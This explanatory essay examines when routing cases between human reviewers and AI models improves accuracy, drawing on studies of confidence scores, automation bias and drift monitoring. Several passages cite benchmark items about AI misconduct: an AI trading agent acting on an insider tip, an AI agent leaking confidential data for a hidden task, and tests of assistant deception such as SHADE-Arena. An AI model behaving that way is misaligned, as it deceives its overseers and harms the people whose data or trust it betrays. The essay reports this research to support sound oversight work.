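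We can estimate how much accuracy a router would gain by using a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.73. Suppose that the model's confidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, with the same spread, and that people's accuracy doesn't vary with that confidence among the questions the model gets right or among those it gets wrong. The best threshold would then send people 58% of the questions that only the model gets wrong and 25% of those that only people get wrong. This would correct errors on 7.4% of all questions and introduce errors on 3.9%, for a net gain of about 3.4 points, roughly a quarter of the oracle's gain.

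The tested rules did worse than this, probably in part because questions on which a model is uncertain are often hard for people too. Shi and colleagues looked at questions on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these questions, people were right more often on cultural knowledge (33 times to 17) but less often on reasoning problems (11 times to 17).

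Developers often calibrate confidence scores, which means rescaling them so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) explains that the usual methods don't fix ranking errors, such as a wrong answer scoring higher than a right one, because they keep the scores in the same order. In one analysis by Xu and colleagues, calibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 6.3 points to 3.4, but AUROC, which measures ranking, rose only from 0.804 to 0.809. Calibration still matters when a rule compares a person's confidence with a model's, because both have to be on the same scale.

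Better routing signals seem possible. Shi and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the same questions five times. Knowing whether four of its answers were right predicted whether the fifth was right with an AUROC of 0.86. A routing rule in actual use wouldn't know which answers were right, but the result suggests that most errors depend on the question rather than chance. Agreement among the five answers scored 0.70 and a specially trained confidence estimator scored 0.73, so both achieved only a little over half of the possible improvement from 0.5, the score for random guessing, to 0.86.

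Predicting people's errors was harder. An estimator trained to predict whether a person would answer correctly reached only 0.61. The ideal rule from the previous section needs predictions of both the model's errors and the person's, so improving the model's confidence estimates is not enough.

For example, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict the prestige of the journal that had published a research idea. The models were more confident when they were right, and Gong and colleagues propose sending uncertain ideas to people. But on management research, the best model was right on 59% of the ideas and the majority vote of journal editors and board members on 42%, so people might do no better than the model on the ideas it is uncertain about.

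### Confidently wrong answers

A confidence threshold never sends people the errors a model makes with high confidence. Xu and colleagues found many such errors in three tests of whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. GPT-5-mini's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5 on these tests, so it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On one test, SHADE-Arena, the model was highly confident but right only 59% of the time. Calibration could lower the model's confidence in every answer but could not identify which answers were wrong.

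The household robot questions in the study by Shi and colleagues had the same problem. On one set of tasks with detailed instructions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the rule that compared confidence kept the model's answer in a tie. As a result, the rule lost 39 human corrections on unsafe tasks with Sonnet and 18 with Gemini.

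A feature of the model's output can help identify errors that its confidence doesn't. In the cultural knowledge dataset, each question has several proposed answers, and the person or model marks each as true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, only people were right on 96 questions and only Sonnet was right on 23. When it marked exactly one, only people were right on 20 and only Sonnet was right on 133. Sending people only the questions with several "true" marks would have added 73 right answers, or six percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for the best of the three rules.

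This pattern is partly a quirk of the dataset, in which 93% of questions have exactly one true answer. A developer could tell the model this and might not need a router. Shi and colleagues also found the pattern in the same data we used here to estimate its benefit, so it would need testing on new questions.

Human strengths observed on one task may not carry over to others. Shi and colleagues wrote routing instructions based on the human strengths that Xu and colleagues had observed, such as recognising social manipulation. They gave these instructions to a language model, which read each question and chose between a person and an AI model. Across the eight datasets, this routing was on average about one point less accurate than the AI model alone and 15 points less accurate than the oracle.

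### A fact-checking task where routing worked

Routing did improve accuracy in a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People and a model judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The model searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times. The model's answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that matched that answer. If the confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority verdict replaced the model's.

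| Method | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing to unassisted people | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Routing to people who saw the model's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on the sentences routed to them. Jain and colleagues say this happened because the model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less than the model's as the model became less confident.

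The gain from routing to unassisted people was only 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, though a range of thresholds also beat the model alone. Taking the majority of several human judgements increased the gain but was not essential, since single unassisted raters in a second round judged 69.3% of the low-confidence sentences correctly on average, well above the model's accuracy.

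Fact-checking may suit routing unusually well because a person can search for evidence that the model missed. Results from Shi and colleagues support this. On 240 factual questions, routing between people and Sonnet raised accuracy from Sonnet's 81.2% to 86.2%, the largest gain for this pairing on any of the eight datasets. But Gemini alone answered 89.2% of the same questions correctly, so switching models would have helped more than adding people.

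### Assistance that removes the corrections

Showing raters a model's suggestions might improve their reviews, but it can also make them repeat the model's errors. Shi and colleagues compared unassisted raters with two assisted groups. One group saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with short explanations. For the other group, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

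| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, Sonnet's candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Overall accuracy, Gemini's smaller questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy changed little because the assisted raters did better where the model was right. A router does not benefit from this improvement, since it could have used the model's answer on those questions. With Sonnet's suggestions, the share of questions that only people got right would fall from 12.7% to about 7%. Even an oracle router would then reach about 72% accuracy instead of 78%.

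In one question, an AI trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and disclosed the tip in a message to its manager. All three unassisted raters correctly said the message was not deceptive. Three other raters saw Sonnet's candidate answers, which included both "yes" and "no", and all three wrongly called the message deceptive. They were less confident than the unassisted raters. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a threshold rule to send the question to a person. That would have corrected the error only if the person had worked without help.

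The study's records do not show that raters joined the groups at random, so differences between the raters may explain part of the decline. The kind of help raters receive also affects their accuracy. Jain and colleagues found that search results and quoted evidence, without the model's verdict, raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right and did not reduce it when the model was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict made raters less accurate when the model was wrong.

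This benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience. By a later round, individual raters working without assistance had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and routing cases to them reached 90.3%. Showing raters the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A hospital that measures the value of assistance when its staff are new could therefore misjudge its value for the same staff some months later.

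### Limits of the data

The oracle's accuracy overstates what any router could achieve, because it includes lucky guesses. In one dataset, raters and models had to say which of two replies a user had preferred, without seeing the earlier conversation. On the test questions, raters were right 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. The oracle reached 70.4%, but an oracle choosing between two independent random guesses would reach 75%. This dataset accounted for nearly a fifth of the oracle's gain over Sonnet in the test by Shi and colleagues.

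Mistakes in the reference answers can also create gains that no rule could predict. Shi and colleagues describe a transcript in which an AI agent sent out confidential data. Assisted raters agreed with the model that this was suspicious, but the reference label was "not suspicious", apparently because it recorded whether the agent had completed its hidden task rather than whether it had behaved suspiciously. A rater who missed the leak would therefore have counted as correcting the model.

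The raters' lack of expertise also limits the findings. Radiologists or fingerprint examiners may correct errors that crowd workers cannot, and may be better at judging when their own answers are likely to be right. Experts might also share more of the model's errors if developers trained it on expert judgements. A hospital therefore cannot infer from these results how its own staff would compare with its model.

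The rules also had little data for learning where people do better. Shi and colleagues fitted them on 794 questions pooled from six datasets, and tested them on two other datasets that contributed no training questions. A hospital that routes one kind of scan could fit a rule to thousands of its own past cases. This would make the task somewhat easier, but only if the cases contain features that indicate who is more likely to be right.

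### Limits of principle

Even perfectly calibrated confidence cannot guarantee that routing will help. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this for yes-or-no questions in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that combines a person's and a model's probabilities into one answer will, in some situations, be less accurate than the worse of the person and the model, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

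An invented set of 250 cases shows how this can happen. In each row, each source gives as many "yes" answers as "no" answers.

| Cases | Model's confidence | Person's confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 90% | 90% | Both right |
| 20 | 90% | 60% | Only the person right |
| 20 | 60% | 90% | Only the model right |
| 30 | 60% | 60% | Both right in 10, both wrong in 20 |

The model is right in 180 of the 200 cases where its confidence is 90%, and in 30 of the 50 where it is 60%, so it is perfectly calibrated. The person's numbers are the same. Each is right in 210 cases (84%), but a rule that follows whichever is more confident is wrong in every disagreement and right in only 190 cases (76%). Following whichever is less confident would be right in 230 (92%).

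Knowing that each source is calibrated is not enough to choose a rule. Choosing one requires past cases in which both sources answered and the truth is known, or some other reason to believe that their predictions are independent. As an exception, Peng and colleagues note that a rule can safely follow a calibrated source that is completely certain. The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not explain the poor average results above. A rule fitted to enough paired cases can avoid the problem.

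*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies when a person can be sure that using a model's advice will reduce their error. This is a different problem from routing. The person makes a forecast, sees the model's, and may then adjust their own. They know how accurate they are and how closely the model's forecasts resemble theirs, but not how closely the model's forecasts follow the truth.

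Let θ be the truth, H the person's forecast and A the model's. If all three follow normal distributions and squared error measures accuracy, an adjustment can guarantee an improvement if and only if:

γ < δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H)

- δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the model's forecast and the truth.
- γ is the highest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the model's.
- Var(H | θ) / Var(H) is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error.

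This condition means that the model must be informative enough, and the person inaccurate enough, to outweigh the errors they may share. If their errors are negatively correlated or uncorrelated, γ is at most zero, and any model with a positive minimum δ can help. Shared errors make the condition harder to meet, especially when the person is a good forecaster. If δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.18 when error makes up 36% of the variation in the person's forecasts, and below 0.05 when error makes up only 10%.

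Shared errors matter because the person learns only from the part of the model's forecast that can't be predicted from their own. If the two forecasts are similar mainly because they contain the same mistakes, that part may lead the person away from the truth.

Byun and Wilder found that human and model errors were positively correlated in two sets of forecasts, with a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, which asks about future events, and 0.216 for the results of 43 social science experiments. When they tried prompts that asked the model to reason differently, the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that case, combining the human and model forecasts reduced squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

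The figure of 0.963 probably overstates how often people and the model misread the same evidence. Forecasts strictly between 0% and 100% all err in the same direction, too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't. If two forecasters each independently picked probabilities at random between 30% and 70% for events that happen half the time, the correlation between their errors would still be about 0.95.

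More capable models may not reduce the overlap between their information and people's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats people and AI as drawing on a common pool of evidence. If that pool stays fixed, the share of the model's information that the person already has stays roughly constant as the model improves.

The strict condition applies only while the model's quality is uncertain. Byun and Wilder also show that if a person knows how their own forecasts and the model's relate to the truth, any additional information in the model's forecasts can reduce the person's error, even if the two sets of forecasts share many errors.

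## How seeing the model's answer changes the reviewer

A paired audit measures how well people do without the model, but a hospital reviewer often sees the model's answer, or at least knows that a rule sent the case for review. Either can change how many of the model's errors the reviewer corrects.

Suppose the model is right in a share p of the cases under review. Showing its answer raises reviewers' accuracy by g points on the cases it gets right and lowers it by l points on those it gets wrong. The overall effect is:

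change in accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × l

Showing the answer therefore helps only if p is greater than l / (g + l). A good routing rule picks cases that the model often gets wrong, so p is lower among referred cases than among all cases. Advice that helps doctors when they see it on every case may therefore do harm when they see it only on referred cases.

### Wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test how wrong AI advice affects physicians. The 44 physicians, who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, worked on six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. Amoei and colleagues report that the wrong advice lowered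 physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model. If the errors harmed only those who consulted it, their loss was about 20 to 26 points. But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap comes from correct advice helping the other group. The trial therefore measures something close to g + l in the formula above, not l alone.

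*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) measured the gain and the loss separately. The researchers asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A routing rule had referred all 80 photographs to people because the model's scores fell in an unreliable range. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 with the model's prediction, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with both and 20 with neither.

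Showing people only the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute the imbalance to overlap between human and model errors. Without a prediction, people were right on 66% of the photographs the model got right, but only 51% of those it got wrong. They already agreed with most of the correct predictions, so seeing those predictions had less room to help. On the photographs the model got wrong, people were close to guessing, and a wrong prediction could easily sway them. Overlap therefore leaves fewer model errors that people can correct and makes people more likely to accept the rest.

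Warning people that a model is fallible may not stop its wrong answers from misleading them. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. They saw predictions from a network that was right about 93% of the time, but the researchers told them its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. Participants were about 19 percentage points less accurate when the prediction was wrong, and being told 70% did not significantly improve their answers on those pairs.

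### Who answers first

Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing the model's may defend their correct answers better. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer on the same 75 MRI scans. They gave an answer, saw the model's answer and then made a final decision, which the researchers compared with biopsy results. The published counts show what happened to each kind of error.

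| Before the radiologist saw the model's answer | Readings | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 307 | Right in 304, wrong in 3 |
| Model-only error | 72 | Right in 64, wrong in 8 |
| Person-only error | 109 | Right in 29, wrong in 80 |
| Shared error | 112 | Wrong in all 112 |

The radiologists gave up only 8 of the 72 correct answers that the model contradicted (11%). Their larger problem was rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). They kept 80 of the 109 wrong answers that the model could have corrected. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, still below the model's 69.3%.

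The table also shows that the radiologist and the model were both wrong on 112 readings, compared with about 68 if their errors had been independent. The phi correlation between their errors is about 0.33. On all 112 readings, the model's answer confirmed the radiologist's mistake.

At least 30 days later, the same radiologists read a summary of their own and the model's accuracy, then judged scans with the model's answer visible from the start. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, their final accuracy was 65.7% when they answered first and 64.7% when they saw the model's answer first. Chen and colleagues changed the order and added the feedback at the same time, so one might have hidden the effect of the other.

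Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 physicians. A version of GPT-4 either gave its opinion on a written case first or commented after the physician had answered. Average scores were 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians scored 75% before they consulted the model, and the model alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. When the model is this strong, a workflow that makes people follow it more will tend to score well. The trial therefore provides little evidence about referred cases, on which the model should be weaker.

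Order can affect the model as well. As noted earlier, the model in this trial repeated the physician's diagnoses far more often when it answered second, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answer. It also included all of the physician's proposed next steps in 52% of cases when it went second, compared with 24% when it went first. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, on only 29 cases from each group, but the gap in diagnoses is too large to dismiss as chance. A hospital can avoid the problem by running the model on the case alone and storing its answer before anyone enters the physician's.

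### Advice on request or after disagreement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested whether people rely on advice more sensibly if it doesn't appear immediately. Their participants were not forensic examiners, and the network was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people could request the network's answer, and did so on 27% of pairs. They followed the answer more often when they had asked for it, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the answer always appeared. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the network's answer but could also request a similarity score for the two faces. They tended to request the score when they doubted the answer. On those pairs, they followed the answer less often and were less accurate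 than on other pairs.

In the third experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the network's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their minds. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, compared with about 92.3% when the advice appeared alongside the photographs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Seeing the contradictions, however, made people less accurate on the pairs that the network got wrong. Their accuracy fell from 74% on their first answers to 62%, because they abandoned about 31 of 192 correct answers. When the advice was visible from the start, people were right on 72% of such pairs.

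The more likely cause of the lower figure is that people gave way when the network contradicted them. Kokje and colleagues attribute it to shared errors, since no advice appears when a person and the network make the same mistake. But they rotated the pairs between conditions, so the same pairs should also have misled people who saw the advice immediately. Each participant saw only three of the network's errors in each condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

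### Too little trust in the model

Radiologists can also judge a model more harshly than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each exam already carried marks from a first reader, either a commercial program or another radiologist, and the second reader made the final decision. For a random half of the exams, the second reader knew whether the marks came from the program or a person.

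| First reader | Sensitivity of first reader alone | Sensitivity after second reading | Specificity of first reader alone | Specificity after second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 83.6% | 85.2% | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 90.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The second readers removed many of the program's false alarms but did little to help it detect more cancers. They dismissed 13 cancers that the program had marked and none that a radiologist had marked. In six of those 13 readings, they did not know whether the marks came from the program or a radiologist, so prejudice against machines cannot be the whole explanation. The program also marked many harmless spots, and a reader who has just rejected one mark may be quicker to reject the next.

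The second readers corrected some kinds of false alarm more often than others. They overruled the program on 63% of large harmless calcium deposits, 46% of small ones and 21% of harmless masses. A rule for referring the program's positive exams to reviewers could take this difference into account.

Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of exams when they knew whether the first reader was an AI program or a radiologist, and in 13.6% when they did not. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as healthy scepticism towards AI. However, the percentages combine exams first read by the program with those first read by radiologists, so they do not show that knowing the program had read an exam led second readers to correct more errors.

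A conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, describes a similar problem in a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The model was more accurate than most of them, but its assistance did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. The model helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, while its uncertain recommendations did harm. This complicates routing by a confidence threshold, which sends people the cases where the model is uncertain.

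### What referral does to the reviewer

Telling reviewers that the model has deferred may change how they behave, even if they never see its answer. In the wildlife experiment, participants were right on 61.9% of photographs when they saw only a note that the model had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they saw no message. The published averages imply that they were right on about 59% when they saw both the note and the model's prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the note made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the note.

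The benefit might fade in regular use. Participants saw the note on only half of the photographs, so those photographs stood out. In a queue that contains only referred cases, every case would carry the same note, and few people can keep up extra concentration on every case for months.

Referred cases are also harder. On about 150,000 test photographs, the wildlife model was right on 97.8% of those it kept and 57.7% of the 1,297 it referred. The researchers estimated the benefit of routing from volunteers' past answers, which were given before anyone knew which photographs a model would refer. People may do better or worse when they face a long run of difficult cases.

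The share of positive cases can also change, for example when a rule refers exams by risk score. Reviewers who see more cancers have reason to call an exam positive on weaker evidence.

A standard model of detection shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader's impressions of healthy and sick patients follow two normal distributions whose averages are two standard deviations apart. If one patient in ten is sick, the threshold that minimises errors detects 46% of sick patients and clears 98% of healthy ones. If half are sick, the best threshold detects 84% and clears 84%. The reader is equally able to tell sick patients from healthy ones in both groups, but misses a smaller share of the sick and raises false alarms for a larger share of the healthy in the second. A hospital that applied error rates from an audit of ordinary cases, where few patients are sick, to the second group would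 expect too many missed patients and too few false alarms.

People seem to adjust in this direction. In a second experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, 78 participants judged sets of face pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% showed different people. They leaned towards answering "same" when pairs of different people were rare, although nobody had told them the proportions. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but the set with the fewest such pairs had only two, so the test could have missed a large effect.

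Referral can also reveal the model's answer when a hospital meant to hide it. If a rule refers only exams the model marked as suspicious, the reviewer can infer the model's answer because the exam is in the queue. Adding some exams the model marked as normal would make this inference less certain, but reviewers would have more exams to read.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers who see only referred cases lose practice on ordinary ones. The wildlife rule would have cut the number of images people had to check from about 109,000 a month to about 1,000. A radiologist whose workload fell by a similar amount might gradually lose the sense of how much normal scans vary, which helps in recognising an abnormal one.

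There is little direct evidence on what happens to reviewers' skills when a rule takes ordinary cases away from them. An article in Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a decline in skill among endoscopists who used AI to help with colonoscopies. These doctors still examined the patients themselves, so their experience is only a rough guide to what happens when reviewers no longer see ordinary cases.

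Practice does not always improve skill, as the passport officers' results showed. A hospital could mix ordinary cases with known answers into the review queue and tell reviewers how they did on them. Adding ten such cases to every 100 referrals would increase the reading by about a tenth and show whether the reviewers' accuracy was falling.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to hide the model's answer. This takes no extra time and keeps the reviewer's conditions close to those of the paired audit. Whether it improves accuracy depends on the gain g and the loss l. The table gives both in percentage points, calculated from the published results. For the face-matching experiment, the comparison is with people's first answers.

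| How people saw the model's answer | Gain where the model was right | Loss where the model was wrong | Showing it helps if the model's accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the photograph (Bondi and colleagues) | 5.1 | 8.7 | 63% |
| After their own answer (Chen and colleagues) | 6.3 | 4.3 | 41% |
| With the face pair (Kokje and colleagues) | 4.6 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Only after a disagreement (Kokje and colleagues) | 6.3 | 12.0 | 66% |

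In the wildlife and fact-checking studies, the models were right on about 60% of the cases that the rules referred. At that accuracy, hiding the answer is better in two rows and showing it is better in two, by about two points at most. But only the wildlife study used referred cases. People follow a model more when they are unsure, so the losses in the other rows might be larger on referred cases. Losses were larger among the assisted crowd workers described in the previous section, who lost almost half of their corrections.

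Hiding the model's answer makes more sense when the model's errors are the dangerous ones. A police force that wants examiners to catch false matches should give l more weight than g, even if average accuracy falls slightly.

Asking reviewers to judge first protected most of the radiologists' correct answers in the prostate study, but it takes longer. Everett and colleagues found that cases took an average of 688 seconds when physicians answered first and 631 seconds when the model answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant. Evidence on whether AI assistance saves time in general is too weak to tell. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies and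 found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with a 95% interval from 4.2 minutes saved to 5.0 minutes lost.

When the model is wrong, people do best if they see evidence without a verdict, at least for the inexperienced raters in the fact-checking study. Such evidence is easier to provide for a factual claim than for a scan. A similarity score for two faces is a poor substitute, because people can read it as a verdict. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who saw only such scores were no more accurate than people who saw the network's verdict, but gave less biased answers.

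The remaining remedy is to send disagreements to a second clinician, as Amoei and colleagues recommend. In the prostate study, the radiologists' first answers disagreed with the model's in 181 of 600 readings, so second readings would have added 30% to the total. After seeing the model's answer, the original radiologists were right in 93 of the 181 disagreements (51%). A second radiologist would have to beat the model, which was right in 109 (60%). The accuracy to beat should be lower on referred cases, because a referral rule that works selects cases on which the model is weak.

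Disagreements can also become more frequent once a model replaces a person. Sossavi and colleagues cite a Swedish trial in which a program replaced one of two radiologists. Independent readings fell by half, but cases needing arbitration rose by 38%. They also cite evidence from the trial that radiologists gave the program's marks less weight than a colleague's during arbitration. A hospital could show the second clinician both answers without saying which is the model's, or neither answer until the clinician has decided. Hiding both would also stop that clinician from siding with a colleague out of loyalty.

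## Keeping a routing rule valid after deployment

A hospital fits a routing rule to past answers from one version of a model and from the staff who worked there at the time. When the model, staff, scanners or patients change, the rule may start sending staff the wrong cases. The hospital can easily miss this, because the model's average accuracy may stay the same or improve.

### How a better model can be a worse partner

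Amoei and colleagues use the term "complementarity drift" for a change that leaves a model less able to make up for clinicians' errors. This can happen even when the model becomes more accurate on average, if its remaining errors shift to the kinds of cases that clinicians also get wrong.

Suppose the hospital in the audit example installs an update that reduces the model's errors from 75 to 60 per 1,000 cases, while the clinician still makes 95. Suppose also, as in the table, that the routing rule still sends the clinician 200 cases, including 70% of the model-only errors and 20% of the person-only errors.

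| | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 75 | 60 |
| Model-only errors | 60 | 20 |
| Person-only errors | 80 | 55 |
| Shared errors | 15 | 40 |
| Errors the clinician corrects | 42 | 14 |
| Errors the clinician introduces | 16 | 11 |
| Errors left after routing | 49 | 57 |

The model makes 15 fewer errors, but the hospital makes eight more. The 200 reviews now prevent only three errors, or one for every 67 reviews. A hospital that would accept at most 20 reviews to prevent one error should find a new rule or let the model decide alone. The error correlation (phi) rises from 0.10 to 0.49, close to the level in the Seoul mammography series. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often real updates have this effect.

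An outdated rule can do harm even if people never make mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which crowd workers labelled objects as defective or not. For each object, players could either accept an AI's recommendation, which earned them 4 cents if right and lost them 16 cents if wrong, or have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time and failed on objects with certain features, such as blue squares. Players made money by learning which recommendations to reject, so in effect they were developing a routing rule.

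After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update made no new errors. If the updated AI failed on objects the old version had got right, they did worse than players who received no update, because they had to learn the new pattern. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would have broken even before the update and earned an average of one cent a round after it, so the players' losses came from the rule they had learned.

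Bansal and colleagues suggest training an updated model with an extra penalty for new errors:

training loss = L + λ × [old model right] × L

L is the usual penalty for a wrong or uncertain answer, the bracket is 1 if the old model got the case right and 0 if not, and λ sets the weight of the extra penalty. In tests on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, the extra penalty avoided some new errors with little loss of accuracy, but avoiding most of them reduced accuracy more. An update with no new errors cannot add shared errors as long as people's answers stay the same. It can still change the confidence scores that a rule uses, so the hospital would have to recheck its thresholds.

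Changes outside the model matter too. A new scanner can shift the model's scores, so a fixed threshold sends more or fewer cases to people. MedTech Dive reports that changes in patient populations or disease patterns can also affect a model. New radiologists may be strong where their predecessors were weak, but a rule learned from the predecessors' answers will not reflect this. A hospital can count referrals every week without knowing the correct answer to any case. A sudden change in the count is a useful warning, but a problem can occur without one, as in the example, where the rule referred 200 cases both before and after the update.

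### Hidden errors among unreviewed cases

To find out whether a rule still works, the hospital needs to know the correct answers for the cases that people did not review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes this problem on social media platforms, where an algorithm decides which posts human moderators see. Moderators label only those posts, so the algorithm's training data leave out the rest, which is known as selective sampling.

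Suppose a hospital handles 10,000 cases a month, sends 2,000 to people and accepts the model's answer in the other 8,000. If the model is wrong in 1% of the unreviewed cases, it makes 80 errors a month that nobody counts. A new scanner might raise that to 240, and the hospital's records would look the same. Retraining the model on reviewed cases may not help, because those cases provide little information about the kinds that the rule never sends to people. Some errors are discovered later, such as when a cancer is diagnosed between screenings, but by then the patient may already have been harmed.

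The hospital can solve this problem by drawing a random sample of the unreviewed cases and establishing the truth about each one. Every unreviewed case has the same chance of selection, so the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate among all of them. The table shows how many cases the hospital needs to sample if the true error rate is 1%.

| Aim | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one error | 299 |
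| An 85% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% | 1,000 |
| An estimate within half a percentage point of the true rate | About 1,520 |

If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 299 cases is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. To detect a rise, the hospital could raise an alarm at 16 or more errors in 1,000 cases, which would happen about 5% of the time if the rate were still 1%. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.5 percentage points takes about 1,500 cases, by the usual formula for a 95% interval (1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005²).

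If a sample of 1,000 contained ten errors, each sampled case would represent eight unreviewed ones, so the hospital would estimate 80 hidden errors that month, with a 95% interval from 44 to 146. Sampling 1,000 cases every month would increase the human workload by half. Sampling 200 a month would increase it by only a tenth, but the hospital would need five months to collect 1,000 cases and might notice a problem late.

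As in the paired audit, the hospital needs an independent reference standard, not just a second reading. After the update in the example, a clinician who reread all 60 cases the model got wrong would get only 20 right. If clinicians also read the sampled cases without seeing the model's answers, the hospital can learn which hidden errors they would have corrected.

Lykouris and Weng object to reserving a fixed part of staff time for labelling, because it wastes capacity and cannot adapt to busy periods. Their algorithm selects a post for labelling when the correct classification for that type of post is uncertain. The selected post gets priority, and at most one such post waits at a time. Each of these reviews should improve the algorithm's classifications more than a review of a randomly chosen post would. But their model assumes that the mix of harmful and harmless posts within each type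 stays fixed. Once the uncertainty about a type is low enough, the algorithm stops selecting posts of that type for extra labels, so it could miss a later change. A hospital that wants to detect drift still needs to review some cases chosen at random.

### Harm to a subgroup

A rule that lowers the total number of errors can still raise the number in one group of patients. The rule that reduced the old model's errors from 75 to 49 corrected 42 errors and introduced 16. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a group whose scans the clinicians seldom see. The totals might break down as follows:

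| Patients | Reviews | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 in the majority | 180 | 40 | 8 | −32 |
| 100 in the smaller group | 20 | 2 | 8 | +6 |

The hospital could avoid the harm by letting the model decide for the smaller group, but it might not recognise the problem in time. If reviews were equally likely to correct and to introduce errors in this group, a split at least as uneven as two to eight would occur by chance about one time in nine. The hospital would need more cases from the group to be confident that review was doing harm. The random sample of unreviewed cases would also include too few of these patients. A sample of 1,000 would include only about 100 from a group that makes up a tenth of the total, so the hospital would have to sample the group separately to reach 299.

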